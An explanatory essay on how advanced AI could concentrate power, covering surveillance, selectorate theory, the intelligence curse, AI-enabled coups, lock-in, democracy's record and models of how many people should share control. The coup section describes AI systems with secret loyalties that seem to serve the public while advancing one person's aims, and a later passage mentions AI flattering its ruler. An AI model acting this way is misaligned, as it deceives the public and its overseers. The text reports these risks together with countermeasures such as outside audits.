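States can also coordinate by agreement. Only nine have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts to limit their spread. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These successes didn't require anyone to rule the world, since a state that gives up one kind of weapon or chemical keeps control of its taxes, laws and territory.

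Nuclear disarmament shows the limits of negotiation. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, yet several decades of talks produced only limited cuts. Bostrom doubts that a greater danger would necessarily bring faster agreement. Negotiators need time to explain the problem, answer objections and set up institutions, and one reluctant state can delay agreement for years, while a new technology might leave them only months. A treaty between states also does little to stop individuals unless each state can police its own people, and a single state that refused to take part could become a haven for attackers.

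Bostrom concludes that only much stronger global governance could provide general protection against dangers of this kind. It would need the power to settle disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation, but not control over every other matter. An international body could have that power, but Bostrom notes that a superpower could too, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. The two are equivalent for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe, but very different for someone who also cares who decides. The argument from danger gives no reason to prefer the international body.

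### Surveillance as a form of control

Bostrom thinks states might need to watch everyone all the time to stop individuals who cannot be deterred. He describes a device with cameras and microphones that each person would wear around the neck. AI would analyse the recordings in real time and alert an officer to any suspicious behaviour. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. The system might have to be in place before a dangerous discovery is made, because someone could misuse the discovery within hours or days of its publication.

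Giving everyone powerful AI and then watching them closely enough to prevent all misuse would still concentrate control, because whoever does the watching would hold the most important power. Bostrom acknowledges the danger and calls a system built for emergencies "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone may one day switch it on. He also doubts that domestic surveillance would do much to prevent wars between states, and says it might make them worse.

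*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* rejects Bostrom's case for universal surveillance even for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe. It argues that surveillance is unnecessary if vaccines, protective equipment or drugs offer enough protection, and insufficient because a state with that much power need not use it to protect anyone. Such a state might even cause a pandemic to stay in power. Critics answered that Bostrom was assuming a technology against which ordinary protection had already failed, and that he had weighed surveillance as one consideration without recommending it overall. That is a fair reading of his paper, which gives no final verdict. The second objection still holds, however, because a state able to prevent a catastrophe might choose not to.

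Bostrom suggests a partial remedy in which several independent parties must agree before the system will operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. This would disperse control over the surveillance, but only as long as no party could force the others to agree.

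## How concentrated control can harm the people under it

A singleton strong enough to stop every arms race could also make mistakes that nobody outside it could correct, which Bostrom lists as a disadvantage in his note on singletons. States can go bad too, but a singleton that went bad would harm the whole civilisation.

Bostrom points out that people under a bad singleton, such as a single world government, would have no better-run countries to help limit the damage. Suppose every government has a 10% chance of turning out badly. Each person would then have a 10% chance of living under a bad government, whether the world had one government or ten equally large countries. But the world of ten countries would almost always contain some better-run ones, which could limit the damage in the others. A stagnant state may fall behind its rivals, or another state may intervene. Some of its people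 may emigrate. Foreign science and technology may filter in, and a more successful society gives reformers and revolutionaries something to copy.

These corrections often fail even now. North Korea's rulers have stayed in power for more than 75 years, even though neighboring South Korea is much richer. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, which would preserve some alternatives to copy. This would protect people only while the singleton stayed good, because a bad one could abolish the variety.

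### How many supporters a ruler needs

A ruler who faces no outside pressure might still serve people to stay in power. *Selectorate theory* is an attempt to predict when. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the selectorate as the people with an institutional say in choosing leaders. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to remain in power. Leaders collect taxes, spend some of the money on public goods, which benefit everyone, and some on private rewards for their supporters, and keep the rest.

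Suppose a ruler has 100 units to spend and needs *W* supporters. The ruler can divide the money among them or buy a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 1 unit to every resident. Each supporter therefore receives either

*100 / W* (private payment) or *1* (public good)

Suppose a ruler can either divide 100 units of money among the supporters the ruler needs or spend it on clean water worth 1 unit to each person. With 10 supporters, each would get 10 units, so they prefer the money. With 1,000 supporters, each would get only 0.1, so the ruler does better by buying the water. The switch comes at 100 supporters. In a country of a million people, the water would be worth a million units in total, but a ruler who needed only 10 supporters would still not buy it, even if that ruler were not cruel.

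Such a ruler might not have to spend all 100 units either. A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains that a leader only has to pay supporters enough to stop them defecting to a rival. That amount depends on how easily the leader can replace them. If a rival picks 10 supporters at random from a selectorate of 20, a defector has a one-in-two chance of being chosen. If the selectorate has 10,000 members, the chance is one in 1,000, so a supporter will stay loyal for much less. A leader therefore keeps the most with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate.

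The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Its creators reported in a 2003 book that coalition size often explained government behaviour better than democracy did. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book's method credited coalition size with everything it had in common with democracy. When they reran the analysis with proper controls for democracy and income, most of the important findings disappeared. In one test, with 2,373 observations of government spending, larger coalitions were associated with lower spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But the book's measure of coalition size came partly from a standard democracy score, so the data were poorly suited to separating the two. Democracies may also serve their people for other reasons, such as shared norms, which a theory about counting supporters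 would miss.

Later evidence from within Tanzania is more favourable. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that districts with smaller winning coalitions received more private goods, a category in which they class maize vouchers and road construction. Districts with larger coalitions had better access to health care and more homes with electricity. Counting roads as private goods is debatable, since people outside the coalition can usually drive on them too.

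### Rulers who no longer need workers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to a world in which AI can replace human labour. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people both because people produce taxes or profits and because they can affect who stays in power. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes gains from educating them. A company that needs scarce staff pays them well and may offer perks such as free laundry. If AI did the work instead, neither would get a return on these investments.

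Drago and Laine's name for the problem comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from such resources, so it has less reason to develop its people's skills. Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger curse, because it would not run out as oil does and could replace soldiers and officials. One sign to watch is where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

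A common objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but the government would no longer have an economic reason to fund the schools.

Oil states are a less gloomy precedent than the name "curse" suggests, however, because some spend generously on welfare while others spend little. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, describe formal models that predict little welfare spending, because the elite gains less from developing the rest of the economy and fears that public services would help opponents to organise. Rentier state theory predicts generous spending, because rulers use it to buy off the public. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had long-serving autocrats and resource income slightly above $8,000 per person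 between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the wealth.

Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to fear of revolt, which made some autocrats share the money. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, from *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, rulers who face revolution can appease people with more public goods or suppress the freedoms that help them organise. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot nearly every serious threat early. They put more hope in the example of Norway, which was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil and now has a public fund worth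 more than $300,000 per resident.

Norway's example also reveals a gap in their argument. Retired people do little paid work, but democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. An electorate without jobs would still be a large winning coalition. Whether AI weakens a government's reasons to serve people therefore depends heavily on whether elections still decide who governs. (Some people also reply that AI would make generosity very cheap.)

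### Taking power with few helpers

Elections bind rulers partly because soldiers and officials can refuse to help a leader who ignores the result. Even a dictator needs people to fight, administer the country and keep its economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need, and they identify three risk factors:

- Institutions could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to one leader.
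- AI systems could have secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the public while advancing somebody's private aims.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and other skills useful for gaining power.

Selectorate theory uses the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, and these changes could shrink that group almost to nothing. A coup leader might begin with human supporters and later replace them with AI, so even the leader's closest allies could not count on a share of the benefits. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose force if AI could do the strikers' work.

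This danger can arise even when AI stays under human control, because a system may reliably obey the wrong person. It can also arise when there are several AI projects, although Davidson and colleagues think that having only one would significantly raise the risk. They make no claim about how many people would try to seize power, so the overall probability is unknown. All three risk factors depend on AI becoming much more capable than it was when their report appeared in April 2025, and two also depend on governments or armies adopting it widely.

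Davidson and colleagues believe that countermeasures could make the risk very low. They want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, several independent groups to have access to the best systems, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. They concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards while seizing power, so their confidence depends on other people being able to stop that. They also advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of a single controller would answer that it is, for the reasons Bostrom gives.

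### Rule that does not wear out

Bad governments eventually end, if only because rulers die and their successors want something else. Power or values become *locked in* when they are practically impossible to reverse. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders might remain in charge indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. Such systems could be copied and would not age, so they could keep following a ruler's instructions after the ruler died.

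A regime need not be invincible for this to matter. If a regime has a constant chance *h* of falling each year, the chance that it survives *t* years is

*(1 − h)^t*

If regimes with concentrated control each had a 3% chance of falling every year, half of them would fall within about 23 years, and only 5% would last a century. If AI cut that chance to 0.01%, it would take about 6,900 years for half of them to fall. These illustrative rates show why someone might worry more about a ruler who is hard to remove than about one who is slightly worse.

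Control of one country would be easier to reverse than control of the world, because outsiders could still intervene. Davidson and colleagues add that countries might lock in treaties against interference, which would rule out that intervention.

Social positions could also become permanent without a coup. Drago and Laine expect wealth to buy more once it can buy AI labour, and talented people without money to have little chance of rising. In a bad version of this future, the people who owned capital when AI replaced workers would become a permanent aristocracy. Even in a good version, where everyone lived at least as comfortably as Norwegians do now, few people could change the wider world. Drago and Laine cite the history *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. A singleton that prevented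 all four would spare people terrible suffering, but it would remove the main forces that have made societies more equal.

However, permanent rule would require an AI that kept its goals through centuries of repairs, upgrades and unexpected events, and building one is a hard technical problem. If the AI's goals changed, the ruler might lose control to it, and the people under them might be no safer. Lock-in is also not always bad, since a constitution that permanently protected basic rights would be a form of it. But even a well-meaning ruler could lock in a moral mistake that later generations would have corrected.

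### What democracy has done for income and health

Nobody has lived under one dominant AI system, so the historical evidence comes from countries whose governments answer to more or fewer people. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 reversals. They estimate that 25 years after a country becomes a democracy, its income per person is about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.7% of extra growth a year.

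The main difficulty is that countries often become democracies during economic trouble. As Acemoglu explained to MIT News, a dictatorship may collapse in a deep recession and leave its successor with several years of low income. In a simple comparison, the recession or the recovery from it could look like an effect of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used three methods. They adjusted for each country's lasting characteristics and recent income; they used recent income to estimate how likely each country was to democratise, and weighted the comparison accordingly; and they used regional waves of democratisation to isolate changes that did not arise from a country's own circumstances. The estimates ranged from about 20% to 25%. The regional method could still give a wrong estimate if a wave affected incomes in some other way, such as through trade, although the researchers tried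 to rule this out.

A 20% gain in income is worthwhile, but it is small compared with the differences between countries. Average income per person in the study was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere, and a 20% gain would raise the lower figure to only about $2,490. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed* (2019) objects that democracy explains hardly any of the gap between the two groups. Acemoglu and colleagues say that democracy would not turn North Korea into South Korea. It would bring the country closer to an average electoral democracy, a group that in 2010 included Bangladesh and Nepal. They find signs that democracy raises income through investment, schooling, health care and economic reform, though this evidence is less clear than the main result.

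Effects on health vary more. Reeves and Sochas (2022), in *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality*, examined 51 transitions, using earlier estimates of how far child mortality in each country departed from its previous trend. On average, child mortality was lower than expected after the transition, but in Grenada and Suriname it was higher. Results were better in the 33 countries where peaceful protest led the transition, and worse in the 14 where violence did. This pattern held after adjusting for every combination of eight other factors, including income and foreign aid. Reeves and Sochas suggest that peaceful movements succeed only by building broad support, and continue to build it once in government. Countries where peaceful protest can succeed may also have had stronger civic groups to begin with, which would improve health whatever the route to democracy.

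*The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* compared adult health in 15 countries that became and stayed democratic and 55 lasting autocracies. It measured each new democracy against a weighted average of autocracies that matched it on income, education, child mortality and other characteristics. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy was about 3% higher in the new democracies, according to *Democracy Matters for Child Health*, mostly because fewer people died of heart disease and other non-communicable diseases. That overview also mentions a few studies that found little or no effect of democracy on health.

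Amartya Sen argued that political accountability helps prevent famine. He claimed that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major one, because journalists report hunger early and a government that faces an election has a strong reason to respond. He contrasted China, where tens of millions died between 1958 and 1961 while officials hid failed harvests, with India, which avoided famine on that scale after independence. Critics have proposed exceptions, and the claim depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. It also doesn't extend to chronic malnutrition, which remained widespread in India and gets less press coverage.

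These studies support the view that governments tend to serve people better when they answer to more of them. They cannot show how large the difference would be under a ruler with advanced AI. Every autocrat in the data still needed workers and soldiers and had foreign rivals, so the record may understate the harm that a ruler without those limits could do. It may also overstate the harm, because democracy seems to raise incomes partly by improving schooling and health, which would matter less to an economy that ran on AI. The studies also don't compare ways of controlling AI, since a democracy can contain one dominant AI company and an autocracy can contain several.

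### Losing influence without a ruler

People could also lose their influence with nobody in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received around 60% of that output for more than a century. If AI replaced workers, both kinds of influence would weaken together.

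This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company replaces staff because AI is cheaper, and a competitor that refuses loses business. As wages disappear, people have less to spend, so companies give less weight to what people want. Governments draw their revenue from AI profits, so they need their citizens less, as in the intelligence curse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

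Institutions might not keep one another in check. For decades, the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. Solving one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

The argument relies mainly on incentives and on comparisons with oil states, whose record is mixed. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful because mass unemployment could cause unrest or a collapse in consumer demand, and either might reduce investment in AI or bring in a government determined to restrict it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply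 that AI might help governments control unrest, and that businesses could increasingly sell to one another.

If they are right, competition between many independent companies and states would drive the process, so dispersed control would not guarantee ordinary people influence. A supporter of a singleton could fairly call this another coordination failure and ask a central authority to limit how far AI replaces people. But that authority would then control an economy that could run without human workers, so it would have little need for the people it was supposed to protect.

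## Whether the character and number of those in control matter

If a government no longer needed people's work, taxes or votes, how it treated them would depend on what those in charge wanted. Their character would matter far more than a president's does now. The number of people in charge might matter too, because a large group is more likely than one person to include someone exceptionally good or dangerous.

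### Whether secure power would make rulers kinder

Some optimists argue that *secure* power would improve rulers, contrary to the usual view that power corrupts. They think most of the suffering under past dictators came from fear, greed and ignorance, and little of it from a wish to hurt anyone. A king who lost his throne might die along with his family, so he had reason to crush anyone who could replace him. Leopold II of Belgium presided over atrocities in the Congo because the rubber trade made him rich. Officials also misled their rulers. One Soviet regional chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

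A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have little reason to behave like this, because nobody could overthrow them, they would not need to rob anyone, and they could get an honest answer to any question. Optimists also think that circumstances change people's characters more than we usually assume. A ruler who began with slightly more goodwill than ill will might therefore become a better person over decades or centuries of safety. One advocate puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a horrible one at 1–10%, given the people most likely to gain control.

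Those figures are one person's guesses, and the advocate admits to being very unsure of them. Even if they are right, a 10% chance of a horrible, irreversible future is an enormous risk. The advocate accepts it only because letting many people have AI that can invent weapons seems worse. The advocate and critics of the argument agree that it would be safer not to build such a system until people understand it better. Both sides would also prefer an AI that acted on human morality to one that obeyed a particular person.

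History cannot settle the matter, because no ruler has ever had secure power. The evidence is also hard to interpret, as Leopold II of Belgium's case shows. He treated Belgians well while his agents brutalised the Congolese. Critics blame his unaccountable power in the Congo, since his character was the same in both places. Optimists attribute the brutality to the Congo's rubber. The Congolese had both less power over him and more rubber than the Belgians, so his case fits either explanation.

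### Why a secure ruler might not improve

Comfort may remove the reasons for moral growth. People often question their values because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never feel the need. Optimists reply that somebody with centuries to spare would surely ask for moral advice eventually. But the ruler might first do something that made such a request impossible, such as altering their own mind to feel permanently satisfied. Suppose that each year there is a small chance *a* that the ruler starts to reflect seriously, and a small chance *b* that they close off the possibility for good. The chance that reflection comes first is about

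*a / (a + b)*

If the two are equally likely each year, the ruler has only an even chance of ever reflecting seriously, however long they live.

Flattery could also spoil the advice. Rulers have often preferred advisers who agree with them, and they might want the same from an AI. Optimists think a superintelligence would be unlikely to flatter by accident, because good strategy requires it to tell truth from wishful thinking. In their view, the ruler would have to order the flattery and would remember doing so. Remembering the order is a weak safeguard, because people who ask friends to be gentle also remember asking and still enjoy the praise.

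Even a ruler whom nobody could harm might want admiration. Optimists think this could help everyone, because the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want. But the ruler could also have the AI make people admire the ruler, and optimists doubt that this would do much harm in itself. They should worry more, because they expect other people's criticism to improve the ruler, and people trained to adore the ruler would not offer any.

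The contest for power may also favour ruthless people. Optimists reply that the powerful are probably only somewhat worse than average, since people also gain power by being trustworthy and cooperative. A modest bias could still matter a great deal. If 1% of people were sadists, and sadists were ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, about 9% of rulers would be sadists. Decent people might also refuse on principle to seize the world. Optimists answer that these people's AI could persuade them that refusing would lead to something worse. But that argument would be just as persuasive to people who wrongly believed they were decent.

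A small group might be safer than one person. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of being a sadist, independently of the others. If three people share control and must all agree, the chance that all three are sadists is only one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is a sadist is about 14%. Sharing control therefore helps only if no member can push the others out. An AI that refused to take sides in their quarrels might ensure this.

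Optimists also expect that reflection would lead most rulers to conclude that other people should be free and should flourish, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to doubt this. People now agree widely on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any aim, so the agreement may conceal very different ultimate goals. Someone who wants to spread a religion and someone who wants to maximise pleasure both need to be healthy. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people have flaws, including the lack of a workable moral framework, as well as too little time to think. Correcting these flaws could take a long time and might fail. A ruler with those flaws could reflect for centuries and still make a terrible mistake, such as refusing to recognise that some AI systems can suffer.

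### When generosity is cheap

Optimists have a simpler argument that doesn't require the ruler to improve. If AI made the world rich enough, even a selfish ruler could make everyone comfortable at almost no personal cost. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the ruler gave away 1% of it, the gift would be worth ten times everything the world produces today.

Critics answer that rich countries could already prevent most homelessness at modest cost, and have not done so. Optimists can say that even a modest cost is noticeable, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence would hardly notice the cost of making everyone rich. Whether that is true depends on what the ruler wants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) includes an example that shows why. Each person's satisfaction is

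*u = √x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g*

Here *x* is the person's spending on basics such as food and shelter; *y* is their spending on something only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves; and *g* is everyone's total spending on something everybody values a little, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Forethought calls things of this last kind *moral public goods*, because people want them to exist for moral reasons. Relieving poverty in distant countries is a present-day example.

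If one ruler had all of the world's $100 trillion, they would spend $400 on basics, the rest on copies, and nothing on anyone else. Because of the square root, each extra dollar of basics adds less than the one before, and after $400 the ruler gains more by spending the next dollar on copies. Each extra copy is worth as much as the last, so the ruler would still spend nothing on anyone else if they were a million times richer.

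A ruler whose private wants ran out would behave very differently, since they could then spend everything else on other people. A third possibility is that the ruler gives away a fixed percentage however rich they become, like the ruler who gives away 1% of a vastly larger economy. Forethought thinks people usually behave this way today, because they rarely give more after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought.

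Abundance makes generosity easy only for rulers who eventually have enough or who set aside a share for others. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that very rich people would have endless wants, because they would soon satisfy any wants that have a limit. For example, a ruler who has all the yachts they want might always want more galaxies populated by people who share their culture.

Several competing rulers might also use up the surplus in an arms race, and those who cared least about ordinary people would be best placed to win it. Optimists expect such a race to be short, but they share the concern, and partly for that reason they prefer a single ruler to a few rivals.

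### How many people should share power

A *powerholder* is a person whose values help determine how society uses its resources. The number of powerholders can differ from the number of independent governments or AI projects. For example, a world democracy with a million voters would have a million powerholders and could still be a singleton.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many powerholders would give the best chance of a future close to the best possible. It assumes that some moral view is correct, by which its author means the view she or he would hold after careful reflection, and sorts powerholders into types:

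- *Bodhisattvas*, a Buddhist term for people who seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing life.
- *Rivals* want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- *Easygoers* want a pleasant life for people in and around our galaxy, and care little about the rest of the universe.
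- *Destroyers* would ruin everything if they could. Forethought adds them in a later version of the model.

After an intelligence explosion, the powerholders hold an auction for space. Easygoers bid for nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones, which make up nearly all the universe's resources, to bodhisattvas and rivals. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal wealth, the share of the possible value that they achieve is

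*B / (B + R)*

and it is zero if there are no bodhisattvas. A single bodhisattva among thousands of easygoers could therefore secure almost everything, provided there are no rivals.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The chance that a randomly chosen person is neither is 0.9998, so the chance that a group of *N* people contains neither is 0.9998^*N*. If the group does contain at least one of them, bodhisattvas end up with half of the distant resources on average. The expected value is therefore

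*½ × (1 − 0.9998^N)*

Adding one destroyer per million people multiplies this by the chance that the group contains none, about 0.999999^*N*. The figures below illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | With one destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
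| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

Going from one powerholder to 1,000 multiplies the expected value by about 900, while going from 10,000 to a million adds only about 16%, even without destroyers. With destroyers, the best number of powerholders at these rates is about 27,000. This is why Forethought considers coups by small groups more important to prevent than gradual forms of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality.

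More powerholders help in this model only because they can trade. If they could not trade and each used an equal share of the universe, bodhisattvas would control one ten-thousandth of it on average, whether there were ten powerholders or ten million. The model therefore requires property rights that even the strongest powerholder respects.

More powerholders could also improve one another's thinking, because equals can disagree without fear, while a lone dictator may be surrounded by yes-men. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having tens or hundreds of powerholders instead of one, as long as they talk to one another. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody who champions a rare but important moral idea. Forethought thinks this helps up to about 10,000 powerholders, by which point the group would probably include somebody willing to have an AI search through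 every known value system for good ideas.

### Paying for what everyone values a little

The auction goes badly if most people are rivals, all wanting distant galaxies for their own purposes. They might still make a deal. Suppose each of *N* powerholders has one unit to spend and values a unit of some moral public good at *m*, compared with 1 for a unit of private spending. Someone who spends the unit privately gets 1. If everyone pays for the shared good instead, there are *N* units of it, which each person values at *m* × *N*. Everyone gains, or at least loses nothing, when

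*N ≥ 1 / m*

If people value the shared good a thousandth as much as their private projects, a deal to pool their resources for the shared good instead needs at least 1,000 powerholders. With a million, everyone would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

Forethought guesses that *m* lies somewhere between one in a million and one, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that assumption, ten powerholders would be enough for a worthwhile deal in one case out of six, 1,000 in half of cases, and a million in every case. Forethought combines this with the results for bodhisattvas to estimate that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to a million.

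However, even when there are enough people to make a deal worthwhile, they may not make it, because each would rather let others pay. In the earlier Forethought example, if the $100 trillion is divided among 10 billion people who cannot coordinate, they spend nothing on the shared good. If they can commit to paying together, each dollar that one person gives brings in $10 billion, and they spend $99 trillion on it. A contract that needed everyone's signature would fail if one person refused, and one that needed only 90% of people to sign would tempt each person to leave it to others. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax its citizens and spend the money on shared goods they vote for.

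Without such a government, spreading power can make matters worse. If private wants become less urgent as people satisfy them, one rich ruler will satisfy their own wants sooner than millions of poorer people will, and may spend more on others. Cooperation doesn't guarantee good aims. People might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or a billion nationalists might prefer a deal among themselves to one that helped the world.

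### How much depends on the assumptions

The rates of bodhisattvas and rivals are guesses. Forethought multiplies three rough estimates: 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those would start from the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from one person in four to one in a million. If one person in four were a bodhisattva and another one in four a rival, the expected value with four powerholders would be 0.47, and there would be little reason to want thousands. If each type were one in a million, the expected value with 10,000 powerholders would be only about 0.01. If there were ten rivals for every bodhisattva, the expected value could never exceed about 0.09, however many people shared power.

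The destroyer rate is even more uncertain. Forethought calls its range of one in 10,000 to one in 100 million a wild guess. Using that range, it finds that adding powerholders stops helping once there are about 10,000. It gives this result less weight because it thinks one person probably could not destroy everything. Others could foresee the danger and demand a verifiable promise before letting anyone leave the solar system. A voter is also much less dangerous than someone with a private superintelligence, so the losses in the table count against giving millions of people unchecked power to destroy, but not against giving them a vote.

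In the model, powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from the world's population, but a group that seized power together would probably be far more alike. In the extreme case, 1,000 conspirators with identical values would be no more likely than one person to include a bodhisattva, and the expected value would be 0.0001 instead of 0.09. Judging a ruling group's diversity by its size may therefore greatly overstate how much that diversity helps.

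The model also assumes that value is linear, so twice the resources in good hands produce twice as much good. If the first resources do more good than later ones, the case for many powerholders is stronger. Suppose value rises with the square root of the bodhisattvas' share. With a single powerholder, equally likely to be a bodhisattva or a rival, the bodhisattvas get everything or nothing, for an average value of 0.5. With a large group, they get half for certain, for a value of about 0.71. Adding powerholders would then keep helping past the point where the benefit levels off in the linear model.

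Forethought's calculation leaves out fairness and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge. Forethought thinks including them would favour wider power, so its best guess is that the right number of powerholders is higher than its models suggest. That seems correct, since 10,000 powerholders in a world of eight billion would be about one person in 800,000. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that almost everyone else would have no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives. In Forethought's model, a lone ruler who happened to be a bodhisattva would achieve the full value of 1, and everyone else's lack of a say would not count as a loss.

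## Counting people helped and choosing where to work

People who want AI to do good need a way to tell whether it does, whoever ends up controlling it. Companies usually report how many people use their products. Users are easy to count, but many gain nothing, and some of those who do better would have done better anyway.

### From people reached to people helped

Suppose a company offers a health app to a whole region. Some of the people who could use the app will do so, and some users will get healthier. But many illnesses clear up by themselves, and users may also see a doctor. The app deserves credit only for the *counterfactual benefit*, the part of the improvement that would not have happened without it. The number of people helped is therefore

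*people reached × share who use it × share of users who gain counterfactually*

The last share is the hardest to measure. If 30% of users got better and 25% would have got better anyway, the app helped 5% of them, although it would appear from a survey of users to have helped 30%. The most reliable method is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the tool and then compare those people with the people who didn't get it.

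Claims about the good that AI does often count the people a system reaches or the people who use it, rather than the people it has helped. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, mention a flood-forecasting model that covers hundreds of millions of people, and report that over two million scientists have used AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both systems may well have done a great deal of good, but these numbers don't show how much.

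Even a correct count of people helped treats a cured cough like a prevented death. Health economists therefore use the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death:

*DALYs = years lost to early death + (years of illness × disability weight)*

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 counts as two. A treatment's *cost per DALY* is its cost divided by the number of DALYs it averts.

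Two imaginary health tools show how much the choice of measure matters.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Users | 2,000,000 (20%) | 160,000 (80%) |
| People helped | 100,000 (5% of users) | 16,000 (10% of users) |
| Gain for each person helped | 0.01 DALY | 0.5 DALY |
| DALYs averted | 1,000 | 8,000 |

Tool A has more than 12 times as many users as Tool B and helps about six times as many people, but it gives each person it helps less than four days of healthy life. Tool B gives each person it helps six months and averts eight times as many DALYs in total. Costs could reverse the ranking again. If A cost $1 million and B cost $16 million, A would avert a DALY for $1,000 and B for $2,000. Someone with a fixed budget would choose A, as long as it could keep expanding at that price.

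When a tool raises people's incomes, adding up the dollars can mislead, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists can correct for this by giving each person's gain a weight:

*weight = (reference income / person's income)^η*

Here *η* (eta) is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Suppose one AI tool earns each of 1,000 office workers on $50,000 a year an extra $500, and another earns each of 1,000 farmers on $500 a year an extra $50. The office tool produces ten times as many dollars. If *η* is 1, a farmer's dollar counts 100 times as much as an office worker's, so the farmers' tool does about ten times as much good. If *η* is 0.5, the two tools do about the same amount of good. The right value of *η* is partly a moral question, so more data alone can't settle it.

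### An AI tutor in Nigeria

DALYs cover only health, so education and other kinds of help need their own measures. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank randomised trial of an AI tutor in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils of about 15 at nine public schools could volunteer for twelve 90-minute English sessions after school with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They worked in pairs at one computer, starting from prompts that told the chatbot to teach rather than just give answers. Teachers kept them on task but gave no lessons. About 52% of eligible pupils volunteered. The researchers randomly chose 657 of them to be offered places, and the other 671 had only their ordinary classes.

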